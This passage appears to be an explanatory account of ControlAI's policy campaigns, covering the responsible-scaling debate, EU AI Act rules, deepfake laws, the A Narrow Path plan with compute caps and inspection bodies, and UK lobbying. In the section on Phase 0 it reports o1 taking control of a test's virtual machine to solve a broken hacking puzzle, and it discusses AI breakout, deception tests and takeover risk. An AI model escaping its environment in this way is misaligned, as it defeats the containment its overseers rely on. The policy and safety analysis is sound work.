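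ControlAI was formed that October to fight the policies. It rented a truck that circled Parliament Square playing a video of Christiano, who gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, and of Sam Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". ControlAI also commissioned a YouGov poll in which, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety*, 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

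In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI claims that it reversed an endorsement of scaling policies, that the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, refused to use the term when asked, and that he gave a speech recognising the extinction risk. The summit's declaration did not endorse scaling policies, but a few days earlier the British government had published guidance that included "responsible capability scaling" among the practices companies might adopt. Only ControlAI credits the campaign with the result. Sunak had other reasons to talk about extinction, since the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the Statement on AI Risk in May.

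### "Pauses done right"

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, published the best-known defence of responsible scaling policies (RSPs), *RSPs are pauses done right*, on 14 October 2023. He argued that anyone who asks for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He said companies and governments could act on such a request, but nobody had told them what a "pause" would consist of.

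His plan depends on distinguishing tests of whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried from tests of whether it would try. He thought developers could do the first kind reliably by training the model to try, but nobody yet knows how to do the second. The first kind is enough while models are too weak to take over. For stronger models, the policy should contain an explicit blank, to be filled in when researchers understand models well enough to rule out deception. If a company's models became that strong before then, it would have to stop.

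Hubinger expected governments to turn the companies' promises into law along the way. He thought governments can easily act when most of an industry has accepted a standard and a few firms are ignoring it, and that companies will give up possible future profits more readily than current ones. He thought the best way to achieve even a permanent stop would be a scaling policy with conditions that no one could meet.

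Hubinger replied to the worry about missing tests by arguing that dangerous abilities tend to arrive together, so a good test for any one of them should give warning of the rest. If he is right, that would greatly weaken Miotti's fifth objection. Otherwise, a company might not discover a dangerous ability until it had trained a model that had it. Miotti's rule would avoid that risk by requiring the proof before training, but it would also stop many models that would have turned out harmless.

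*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* is more guarded. Christiano thought very good policies might cut the risk tenfold, but that a company that still left a 1% chance of extinction could hardly call itself responsible. He also wanted regulation, and thought a lasting global pause would be safer still if it covered chip production. If only the West stopped training large models while factories kept producing chips, developers could catch up very quickly once the pause ended, or the work could move to countries with laxer rules. A commenter replied that researchers had looked for historical examples of such a catch-up and found none, and that the policies let companies appear safe while continuing to scale.

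### The quarrel over candour

Ten days after Hubinger's post, Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety community of dishonesty. They said they had met many people who privately thought that all work towards AGI should stop, but who publicly supported scaling policies because a stop seemed unachievable. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They called it lying for personal gain, because the people who did it gained influence.

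They also made the practical complaint that when they asked for a stop, people told them most safety researchers disagreed, and that the AI companies used this against them. They named Christiano as the worst case and proposed, as a simple test, that anyone who believed a saner world would stop could write so in public.

Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and linked to his post on scaling policies, which he said he had written the week before. In it he wrote that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. Leahy and Alfour were right about his view but wrong that he would not state it, since this is very close to the sentence they had asked for.

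Hubinger went further, saying he would press a button to stop all AGI progress for fifty years if he had one, but he did not want to lobby governments for a general pause. He thought scientists had helped the climate cause by saying publicly that climate change was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

Others denied holding the belief at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that many of the accused thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%, so they did not secretly agree with Leahy and Alfour. He also thought the essay confused a pause in training large models with a halt to all progress, including chips. He was unsure that a training pause would help much, and expected a complete halt to be extremely hard to achieve. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the accused to someone who wants a minimum wage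 of $20 but campaigns for $15, which is honest as long as the person doesn't conceal the preference for $20.

The charge was fairer when applied to people who worked in or around AI policy. Eli Tyre, who agreed with most of the essay but not with its framing, had talked with a number of them. He thought they often argued for regulation by citing biological weapons, a danger they did believe in, and left out the AI takeover that worried them more. Readers discussed Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had answered "I don't know" when a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI. Some thought he had evaded the question, while another thought he had taken it to be about timing. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to Washington recalled making much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but had since become more sympathetic to those who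 work with government. Alfour maintained in *On lies and liars* that lies of omission are lies.

One weakness of the essay is that it does not mention ControlAI, although Leahy advised the group and Miotti worked at Conjecture. ControlAI was running its campaign anonymously, and its website did not name Miotti as director until after 18 October. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, estimated a 97% chance that at least one of the essay's authors was connected to ControlAI. He also objected that accusing people of bad faith makes discussion almost impossible, because nobody can then take the other side's words at face value. The replies partly support him, since many are about the meaning of "lie". But they also include clearer statements from Christiano and Hubinger than most politicians would have heard from either.

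### What became of the promises

In *Taking control*, Miotti imagined that countries would consider a treaty at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and that most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. The second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced no treaty. Instead, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks that closely resembled responsible scaling policies, an idea ControlAI may have kept out of the Bletchley declaration six months earlier.

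The companies did not keep up with Hubinger's plan either. At the start of 2025, a reviewer of his post noted that even Anthropic had not yet set requirements for its fourth safety level, and that governments seemed unlikely to make the policies binding soon. The reviewer concluded that voluntary policies were not pauses done right, though international regulation along the same lines might be. Hubinger replied that his plan had included regulation from the second step. Anthropic later wrote thresholds for the fourth level, which define when stricter safeguards become necessary but do not provide those safeguards. Hubinger has pointed out that the company tested Claude Opus 4 against two of these thresholds before release.

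In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said the company had originally promised to stop building AI tools if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

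Miotti had predicted almost exactly this in his second objection. He warned that the policies allowed a company to set aside its promise because of a rival's actions, and the company that had gone furthest with such promises has now made the rival's position part of the rule. Less than seven months later, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that he too thinks one company cannot do it alone. Still, the change does not fully vindicate Miotti over Hubinger, because both of their plans required governments to step in, and neither got a law that would stop a company from scaling.

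### Foundation models in the EU AI Act

The European Union was the only government close to passing a binding law. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy proposed replacing its rules for foundation models with "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) attributed this to pressure from two European developers, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and noted that the codes would have had no outside checks or penalties.

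ControlAI campaigned against the proposal, arguing in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that an exemption would leave the most powerful AI unregulated and shift the burden to small firms, which would be liable for faults in models they had only bought access to. This was a good argument to use in Brussels, where the exemption's supporters said they were protecting European start-ups.

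The final Act did not include the exemption. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to the firms that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, though providers of some open-source models have lighter duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine providers that do not comply. The Act kept codes in a smaller role, as a way for companies to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

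ControlAI counts this as an achievement, but there is no independent evidence that its campaign decided the outcome. It was a small and very new member of a large opposition to dropping the rules on foundation models. The European Parliament had voted for such rules in June, four months before ControlAI existed. AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping them. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued for keeping them, and Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* reported that dozens of European non-profits had concerns about the negotiations, including corporate interference in the rules for these models.

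The law was also much weaker than what Miotti had asked for in October. Its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times his proposed cap, and a company that crosses it takes on extra duties but does not need permission to continue.

### The campaign against deepfakes

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. British law already punished people for sharing sexual deepfakes of others without consent. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* demanded liability for the whole supply chain, including AI developers who produce the technology, people who use it to create deepfakes and those who help spread them.

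According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators publicly supported the policy, and the group drafted bills for Britain and the United States. ControlAI also claims to have led an international coalition whose members came mostly from outside the field of AI risk. Lord Browne, who now advises ControlAI on superintelligence, was one of the parliamentary supporters.

The campaign overlapped with a well-known open letter from outside ControlAI, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organised it, as Claims Journal's *'AI Godfather', Others Urge More Deepfake Regulation in Open Letter* (2024) reports. More than 850 people had signed within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). They wanted criminal penalties for people who knowingly make or spread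 harmful deepfakes, and a duty on developers to prevent their products from being misused in this way. The letter's press release, *More than 300 international experts release open letter* (2024), mentioned that a group of British politicians had begun campaigning for similar measures the week before.

Lawmakers have since adopted part of this programme:

- In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.
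- In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.
- In the European Union, amendments to the AI Act ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

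The British Act moved the law from sharing to making, as ControlAI had wanted. But these measures are mostly about sexual images, and the British and American ones punish users and platforms more than the companies that build the models. None creates general liability across the supply chain, which was the centre of ControlAI's proposal.

No source outside ControlAI shows that its campaign produced these laws. Lawmakers had many other reasons to act. According to the open letter's press release, pornography made up 98% of deepfake videos online, and nearly all of it depicted women. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift had also spread widely a few weeks before the letter. By the end of the campaign, dozens of legislators had signed on to one of ControlAI's demands, and the group had gained some practice at drafting bills.

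## The licences, prohibitions and institutions proposed in A Narrow Path

ControlAI returned to superintelligence in October 2024, four months after the deepfake campaign ended, with *A Narrow Path*. The plan sets out what governments would have to do to remove the extinction risk from AI for at least 20 years. ControlAI wrote it because it had found no other plan that tried to cover this in full.

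A Narrow Path proposes three phases. Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries would adopt immediately to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing when countries or companies compete. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would work out how to build what ControlAI calls transformative AI, which could automate much human work but would stay under human control.

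Andrea Miotti went through the phases with the host, Gus Docker, in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years and thought governments would need about 20 to build the necessary institutions and science. Setting a definite number also forced ControlAI to ask whether each set of measures would hold that long, while policy writers usually ask only whether a measure would help a little.

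### The four conditions of Phase 0

Phase 0 depends on four conditions:

1. No AIs improving AIs.
2. No AIs capable of breaking out of their environment.
3. No unbounded AIs, meaning systems whose abilities the developer cannot predict.
4. A limit on general intelligence, so that no AI becomes superhuman at general tasks.

The first two prohibitions keep the rest from being bypassed. An AI that can improve itself will soon exceed any limit on its abilities, and one that can leave its environment will get past any restriction on what it can access.

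The first condition prohibits "found systems" from improving other found systems. ControlAI coined the term for AIs that developers grow by mathematical optimisation, so that the condition would not cover ordinary software. People may still improve AIs, and handwritten code may still optimise other handwritten code.

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti said that he would not, for example, allow GPT-4 to help considerably with the development of GPT-5, but that a company could use AI to transcribe its meetings about GPT-5, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips. Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses code written by a language model to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti said that this was a matter of degree and that courts would have to settle the borderline cases.

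That answer was reasonable in 2024, but the borderline cases have since become normal practice. Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research Claude now leads suggest that the rule would forbid much of what a leading company does every day. In October 2024, one blogger who appreciated ControlAI's effort already thought that its conditions were burdensome and that the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular.

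Miotti illustrated the second condition with an example from the previous month. OpenAI had given its new model, o1, a hacking puzzle that turned out to be broken. The model gained control of the virtual machine running the puzzle, started a new environment there and solved the puzzle in it. Miotti acknowledged that o1 never left the server and that people disagreed about whether it had broken out. He wanted outside inspectors to decide such cases, because a company would otherwise be judging itself.

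Docker suggested that companies would prevent escapes anyway, since a runaway system could get them into legal trouble. Miotti replied that everyone also has an incentive not to go extinct, yet the companies were still taking that risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports him, since OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents inside the test and failed to. A law would not have repaired the test environment, but under this condition a developer that finds such an ability must remove or contain it, or else give up the model.

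The third condition, which comes from engineering, is that AI developers be able to state a system's limits before they deploy it. ControlAI wants them to do what bridge designers do when they calculate how much weight a bridge can carry before anyone builds it. Narrow systems meet this condition easily. A program that is trained only on medical scans and can only report cancer will not hack a bank, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins.

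Miotti thought a general system could also pass if its developer showed that it lacks each ability on a list of dangerous or illegal ones, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. One way would be to train it without chemistry data, provided that it could not work out the chemistry from the rest of its training. This would be hard with a chatbot, which learns from a large part of the web. Miotti observed that people may still be discovering new abilities in a model a year after its developer tested it. Probably no general chatbot on sale today could meet the condition if a regulator applied it strictly. ControlAI's assurance that it would leave most AI alone may be true of most kinds of AI, but the most widely used assistants would be at risk.

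### Applying for a licence

National regulators would enforce these conditions, and ControlAI wants the regulators to be independent of political decisions. Developers would need a licence for any model above a certain size. They could deploy a system only with a valid safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe for its intended use. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and be able to shut down what those customers are running.

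The regulators would be able to stop a training run or a whole project, revoke a licence permanently, have a team fired and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

A hypothetical company, Larch, wants to train a general assistant with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a country that requires a licence above 10²⁵. It applies before training starts and names the data centre it will use. The data centre's operator confirms Larch's identity and its own ability to cut off the run. The regulator then asks how Larch will develop its training method, learns that the company's previous model will do most of the work, and refuses the licence under the first condition.

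Larch applies again, this time with its own engineers doing the work, and gets permission to train. Inspectors then test the model in a sealed environment, and it doesn't try to get out. It also does worse than a group of remote workers given the same tasks. But Larch still has to show what the model cannot do. Its tests show only that the model nearly always refuses to help with biological weapons, not that it is unable to, so the regulator doesn't let Larch deploy it. A second company, which has trained an equally large model on protein data alone, gets its approval.

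Larch has now paid for a model it cannot sell. Investors would foresee this and might fund narrow systems instead, as ControlAI wants. But the refused model still exists, and somebody could steal it. A rule that a regulator can apply before training avoids both problems, which is why so much of the plan depends on computing power.

### A speed limit for data centres

Besides the size of a training run, ControlAI would limit the computing power of each data centre. A data centre's speed, the number of operations it can do per second, sets a minimum time for a run of any given size:

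minimum training time = training compute ÷ computing speed

If a data centre is limited to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. About 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that speed at full efficiency. In practice, training uses perhaps 40% of what chips can do, so the run would take about three days, and larger runs would take proportionally longer.

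| Training compute | Minimum time at 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 116 days |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.2 years |

Miotti took the idea from nuclear arms control, where experts estimate a country's "breakout time", which is how long it would need to make material for a bomb if it broke its promises. He said a developer who wanted to break the rules would have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years to train a much larger model.

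How long an illegal training run would take depends on where the limits are set. If the law banned runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and capped data centres at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a data centre running at the cap could do ten times the permitted computation in 12 days, leaving inspectors little time to notice. A cap of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would stretch the same run to more than three years, but about 1,000 H100s reach that speed, so governments would have to break up the big data centres that now serve millions of users. Miotti described the limit he had in mind as "pretty high", which suggests a shorter delay.

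Docker asked whether a developer could hide a huge training run by spreading it across a hundred data centres. Miotti answered that this is inefficient, since chips in training constantly exchange data and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a building. He expected monitoring and sanctions to address the remaining risk. His answer is weaker than it sounds, because researchers are trying to improve distributed training and nothing he described on the podcast would forbid that research.

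### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap does as much as a run of this size would have done at the start:

equivalent compute = cap × *gᵗ*

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence would cause human extinction, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the factor is about 3 and thinks the recent trend is much faster. With a factor of 3, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would after five years allow what had once taken

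10²⁵ × 3⁵ = 10²⁵ × 243 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

With a factor of 6, the result is 7.8 × 10²⁸. Without any change, the law would permit models equivalent to ones that had previously needed hundreds or thousands of times the legal compute limit.

A regulator could lower the cap each year to keep up. At a factor of 3 a year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²² after five years and about 3 × 10¹⁵ after 20, which a single H100 can do in about three seconds. Progress might not continue at that rate for that long, and a cap would probably slow it, because researchers need large training runs to test some of their ideas. But a falling cap can't be enough on its own over the 20 years that ControlAI chose as its target.

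LawAI, which works on the law of AI, warned in comments on a draft policy report for California that better algorithms could make thresholds based on training compute obsolete. In 2023, Miotti had relied on updated thresholds as a safeguard. On the podcast a year later, he did not mention a schedule for lowering the cap. He proposed instead that if an AI does better than remote workers at their own tasks, regulators should treat it as though it had crossed the compute threshold, however little computing went into it.

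The remote-worker test has an advantage over a cap on training compute because it would also capture the gains that some models, such as o1, make by computing for longer when they answer a question. Miotti also preferred it to the usual AI benchmarks. He said those mostly show which model is ahead of which, while governments need to know whether a model can do 80% or 90% of a salesperson's job.

Somebody has to choose the test's tasks and workers, and that choice could decide the result. Miotti agreed that the first attempts would be imperfect and wanted governments and economists to start on them. A harder problem to fix is that the test applies only after a model has been trained. Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers point out that nobody can know a model's capabilities before then, when it may be too late to contain it. ControlAI proposes combining the test, which stays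 up to date, with a compute cap, which applies before training but goes out of date. Using both is better than using either one, but a dangerous model that needed little computing would stay under the cap and face the test only after training.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

In November 2025 MIRI's researchers published a plan that closes part of this gap by restricting research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. It would also prohibit research into better algorithms where that research brings superintelligence nearer. ControlAI's plan would stop AIs from improving AIs but let human researchers continue, although people made most of the past algorithmic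 progress that makes a compute cap less effective.

The ban would apply to quite small projects. A training run at the upper threshold costs around a million dollars, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researchers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computing, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about five times as much. Miotti proposed the same cap in 2023, but if methods improve threefold each year, a run of that size in 2025 could achieve what would have taken about nine times as much computing in 2023.

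| Law or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower threshold | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, upper threshold | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | Only an international laboratory may train |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The law treats the model as a frontier model |

Other treaty proposals differ just as widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above 10²³ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and others would replace numbers with levels of risk, described as tolerable or unacceptable. These levels do not go out of date as a FLOP figure does, but regulators would have to measure the risk, which nobody currently knows how to do.

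MIRI's researchers admit that nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need either. Companies forecast a large model's performance from small experiments using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate training compute to how well a model predicts text. These formulas do not show at what point a model could automate AI research, for example, and they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same. The researchers therefore call their cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement starts. They set the cap low because setting it too high could be fatal, which they consider worse than losing some of AI's benefits.

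Between the two thresholds, inspectors would compare a developer's methods with a list of those that existed before the agreement. A newer method would be evidence of forbidden research. Nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP, so the agreement also depends on no secret discovery making such small runs dangerous.

The agreement would require monitoring of any cluster with the power of 16 H100s, but the researchers doubt that governments could reliably find clusters that small. Sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice, but only about a week to reach 10²². One reader thought 10²⁰ FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence, and argued that a plan should not depend on a limit that low because no government could enforce it. If 10²⁰ FLOP is enough, every plan based on limiting compute fails, including ControlAI's.

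Another reader pointed out that the proposed ban would apply far below the level that European or Californian law treats as exceptional. The researchers agreed that lawmakers had chosen their figures for political reasons and said they themselves had concentrated on safety. Scher and colleagues would let a small council, at first only the United States and China, adjust the thresholds, because changes take longer when more countries have to agree. The cap loses two-thirds of its force every year, so a treaty conference would be too slow to update it.

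*The Closing Window* (2026) uses a regime like MIRI's to ask how long governments will still be able to restrain AI if they decide to. The regime would forbid research on distributed training, which would help with the problem Docker raised. It would let people keep using existing AI systems, since these are not catastrophically dangerous. But if a dangerous enough model can run on a few chips, a limit on training would come too late, and governments would have to gather up and monitor even small clusters.

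### The international institutions of Phase 1

A country that limits its own developers may drop those limits if it sees other countries advancing faster. To prevent this, ControlAI proposes an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track the world's computing power, make sure each member has a licensing system and check that members enforce the safety conditions. Members could also monitor one another.

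Miotti thinks nuclear technology is a good model because AI, like a bomb, depends on something physical that governments can count. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. An important difference, in his view, is that an AI agent can act without a person using it, and may work out what its inspectors will do next. This is a reason to inspect more strictly than the IAEA does, but it also means that methods that work for uranium may not be enough for AI.

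The second institution is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, or GUARD. Its researchers would work under the kind of security used for military secrets, on systems more advanced than private companies would be allowed to build. Once they had shown that a system was safe, the member countries would share the benefits. GUARD resembles MAGIC, the single laboratory in ControlAI's 2023 proposal, but its stated aim is transformative AI, which Miotti stressed does not include superintelligence. He also hoped that a joint project would keep any one country from building superintelligence alone, by accident or on purpose.

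Docker asked why a country like Nigeria should sign, when its economy might grow faster if it stayed out and used whatever AI it liked. Miotti answered that superintelligence would threaten Nigeria as much as anyone, and that members would receive what GUARD produced. Docker doubted that GUARD would share its discoveries, since powerful ones can do harm as well as good. Miotti conceded that a stronger AlphaFold could help someone design a new disease, and that GUARD might have to release some results only to governments.

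Nigeria would accept limits now in exchange for a share of future technology, which it would receive only if GUARD could prove the technology safe and decided it was not too dangerous to share. These conditions weaken the offer. A country with no AI companies gives up little by signing and might well accept anyway, but the offer is much less attractive to countries that could build such technology themselves, which are the countries the plan needs most.

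Miotti's strongest argument for Phase 1 is that the alternatives are worse. A country that believes superintelligence would kill everyone must either persuade its rivals to stop or force them, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning as evidence that countries can give up a useful technology. The convention is a mixed precedent, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The convention did not provide for inspections, which might have caught that programme. ControlAI's commission would carry out inspections.

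Docker also warned that a body able to control what everyone on earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that people already accept a ban on building nuclear bombs in their backyards. He argued that early control is also less intrusive, because once dangerous AI is in every home, only mass surveillance could keep people safe. This argument is persuasive as long as the rules apply to a few hundred large data centres, but less so if better algorithms shrink dangerous models enough for anyone to run them, since enforcing the plan would then need much the same surveillance.

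### What the final phase would build

Phase 2 starts only when the bans are working and the international system is stable. Its aim is to develop AI that can do any work people want to delegate and whose limits its makers can state in advance. For this, ControlAI wants a science of intelligence, starting with a way to measure it. Miotti compared the present situation to the time before thermometers, when people could feel the difference between hot and cold water but could not give it a number. If scientists could measure intelligence and knew how much of it would make an AI uncontrollable, governments could set a limit safely below that point.

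Developers would also write down exactly what an AI may and may not do, and prove mathematically that it complies. Engineers already do this for some software in military helicopters and nuclear plants, but the proofs are slow and expensive, and the programs are much smaller and simpler than a language model. Miotti suggested starting with parts of a system, or with proofs that hold under certain assumptions, such as that the AI has no internet access. He mentioned a British government research programme on specifications for AI, and thought that narrow AIs, like DeepMind's mathematical system AlphaProof, could help write the proofs.

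Docker was sceptical, because engineers built working steam engines long before anyone had a theory of heat, and learned from accidents. Miotti agreed that developers can build AI without a theory, and said that companies were doing so. But people survived exploding steam engines and could try again. They might not get that chance after a failure with superintelligence. The physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb had a theory, so they could at least calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere.

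He added that some later bombs had still been far more powerful than their makers expected. The best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test in 1954, was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted and spread fallout over inhabited islands. A theory makes such mistakes smaller and rarer but does not rule them out, so even a successful Phase 2 would leave some risk.

Miotti thought Phase 2 would leave some problems unsolved. Whoever controlled transformative AI would have enormous economic and military power, which is one reason A Narrow Path proposes GUARD. Societies would also have to decide how to share the wealth and which jobs to keep for people, perhaps including politics. He thought technology could not resolve these questions, because people want incompatible things and some want to be better off than everyone else.

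At least in Miotti's account, ControlAI gives no conditions under which anyone might eventually build superintelligence itself. A 20-year ban leaves open what happens when it expires. If the new science showed how to control a superintelligence, there would be pressure to build one. If it didn't, governments would have to renew the ban with far better algorithms in circulation than when it began.

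### Criticism from the Apart Research sprint

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, invited participants to look for weaknesses in the plan. One entrant tested how it would work in China, and much of the result also applies to other countries.

The entrant first addressed the independent regulator. In a one-party state, no agency is really independent of political decisions, and the entrant expected officials to make small concessions, such as accepting an incomplete report on a training run, until the regulator was helping a company build something forbidden. The entrant proposed requiring a regulator to be competent and open to inspection, whether or not it is independent. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with Party-led agencies and visits from the IAEA.

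Democracies have the same problem in a milder form. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, two of which crashed and killed 346 people. The regulator's formal independence did not prevent that, so the entrant's proposal would probably improve the plan everywhere.

Local governments may not enforce the rules either. Officials who depend on the jobs and prestige an AI company brings to their city have reasons to delay an inspection. The entrant recalled China's campaign against air pollution, when officials in two provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry. That changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

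A third criticism was that a company could train several models, each below the threshold, and later merge them into a much more capable one. In the entrant's scenario, the company's internal review board approves each model, and the regulator reads only the paperwork. Counting the computing used for all the models together would close this loophole only if the regulator knew that they belonged together. The entrant suggested that companies record a model's parameters at intervals during training, so that inspectors could check afterwards how it was made.

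The entrant also noted that Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 were catching up with larger Western ones on far less training compute, so the erosion described above is already under way. The last criticism was that ControlAI waits until Phase 1, after the system is running, to deal with countries that break the agreement, even though a country that can make its own chips loses little by leaving. The entrant wanted rewards for staying in the agreement to be available from the beginning.

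Another entry found that the rules on AI capabilities were not technically sound, that the licensing system was unfair and that states needed stronger incentives to sign. It also said that ControlAI had not planned for rare and extreme events. The charge of unfairness has some merit, because a large company can pay for lawyers, safety tests and a model that is refused a licence more easily than a small one. However, the narrow products that many small companies make would qualify more easily.

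The second entry recommended oversight starting with chip manufacturing and a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it. The moratorium would be stricter than ControlAI's plan, though perhaps only slightly if general models could not get a licence under that plan. Even with these changes, the entry did not guarantee that the plan would prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

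## How ControlAI lobbies UK parliamentarians

A Narrow Path proposes licences and bans that only a legislature can enact. In November 2024, a month after publishing the plan, ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians one at a time about the extinction risk from AI. It later published its method as the Direct Institutional Plan, a guide for anyone who wants to do the same in their own country.

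In the guide, ControlAI tells readers first to design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, and then to inform everyone who matters in a democracy and persuade them to take a position on those policies. This group includes lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. ControlAI calls it "a massive failure of civic engagement" that nobody had genuinely tried this before. Asking lawmakers for meetings is ordinary lobbying, but opening the conversation with human extinction was unusual. Leahy and Alfour had accused other people in AI safety of avoiding the subject.

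In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author compared the British campaign with eight others. They describe how it works as a funnel with five stages:

1. ControlAI's staff write to a parliamentarian they have never met.
2. They brief those who agree to a meeting, online or in person.
3. They ask the parliamentarian to sign a short statement, which ControlAI publishes with the names of its supporters.
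4. The signatory makes the case in public.
5. The signatory takes it up in Parliament, for example by securing a debate or proposing an amendment.

### Meetings and signatures

About three of ControlAI's nine to 15 employees lobbied British lawmakers, starting with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026, which lgonza puts at about 16 months after the first cold emails, they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 were members of the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which have no vote on Acts of the UK Parliament.

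About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, up from just over a third in the first three months. That is a high rate, but it does not account for the whole list. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, they would have produced

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures

The other 47 or so people probably needed less persuading. Some signed by email and others before their meeting started, and lgonza excludes both groups from the rate. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are also likely to be more interested in the subject than those who ignore the email, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of Parliament this way.

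ControlAI also gives the public an online tool for writing to their representatives. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter are in Britain, and they have sent over 10,000 emails. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to these emails, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature.

The total grew quickly at first, passing 20 in early 2025 and 100 by that December, when City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported on the campaign. Growth then seems to have slowed. At the end of July 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the number at "more than 125", close to the May figure. The list ControlAI published that spring had 120 names, including 44 MPs, who make up under 7% of the House of Commons.

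### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is four sentences long and does not mention a ban. It first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the extinction risk a global priority. Signatories have to accept only that these people said so, which is a matter of record. It then praises specialised AI for boosting science and public services, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it urges Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

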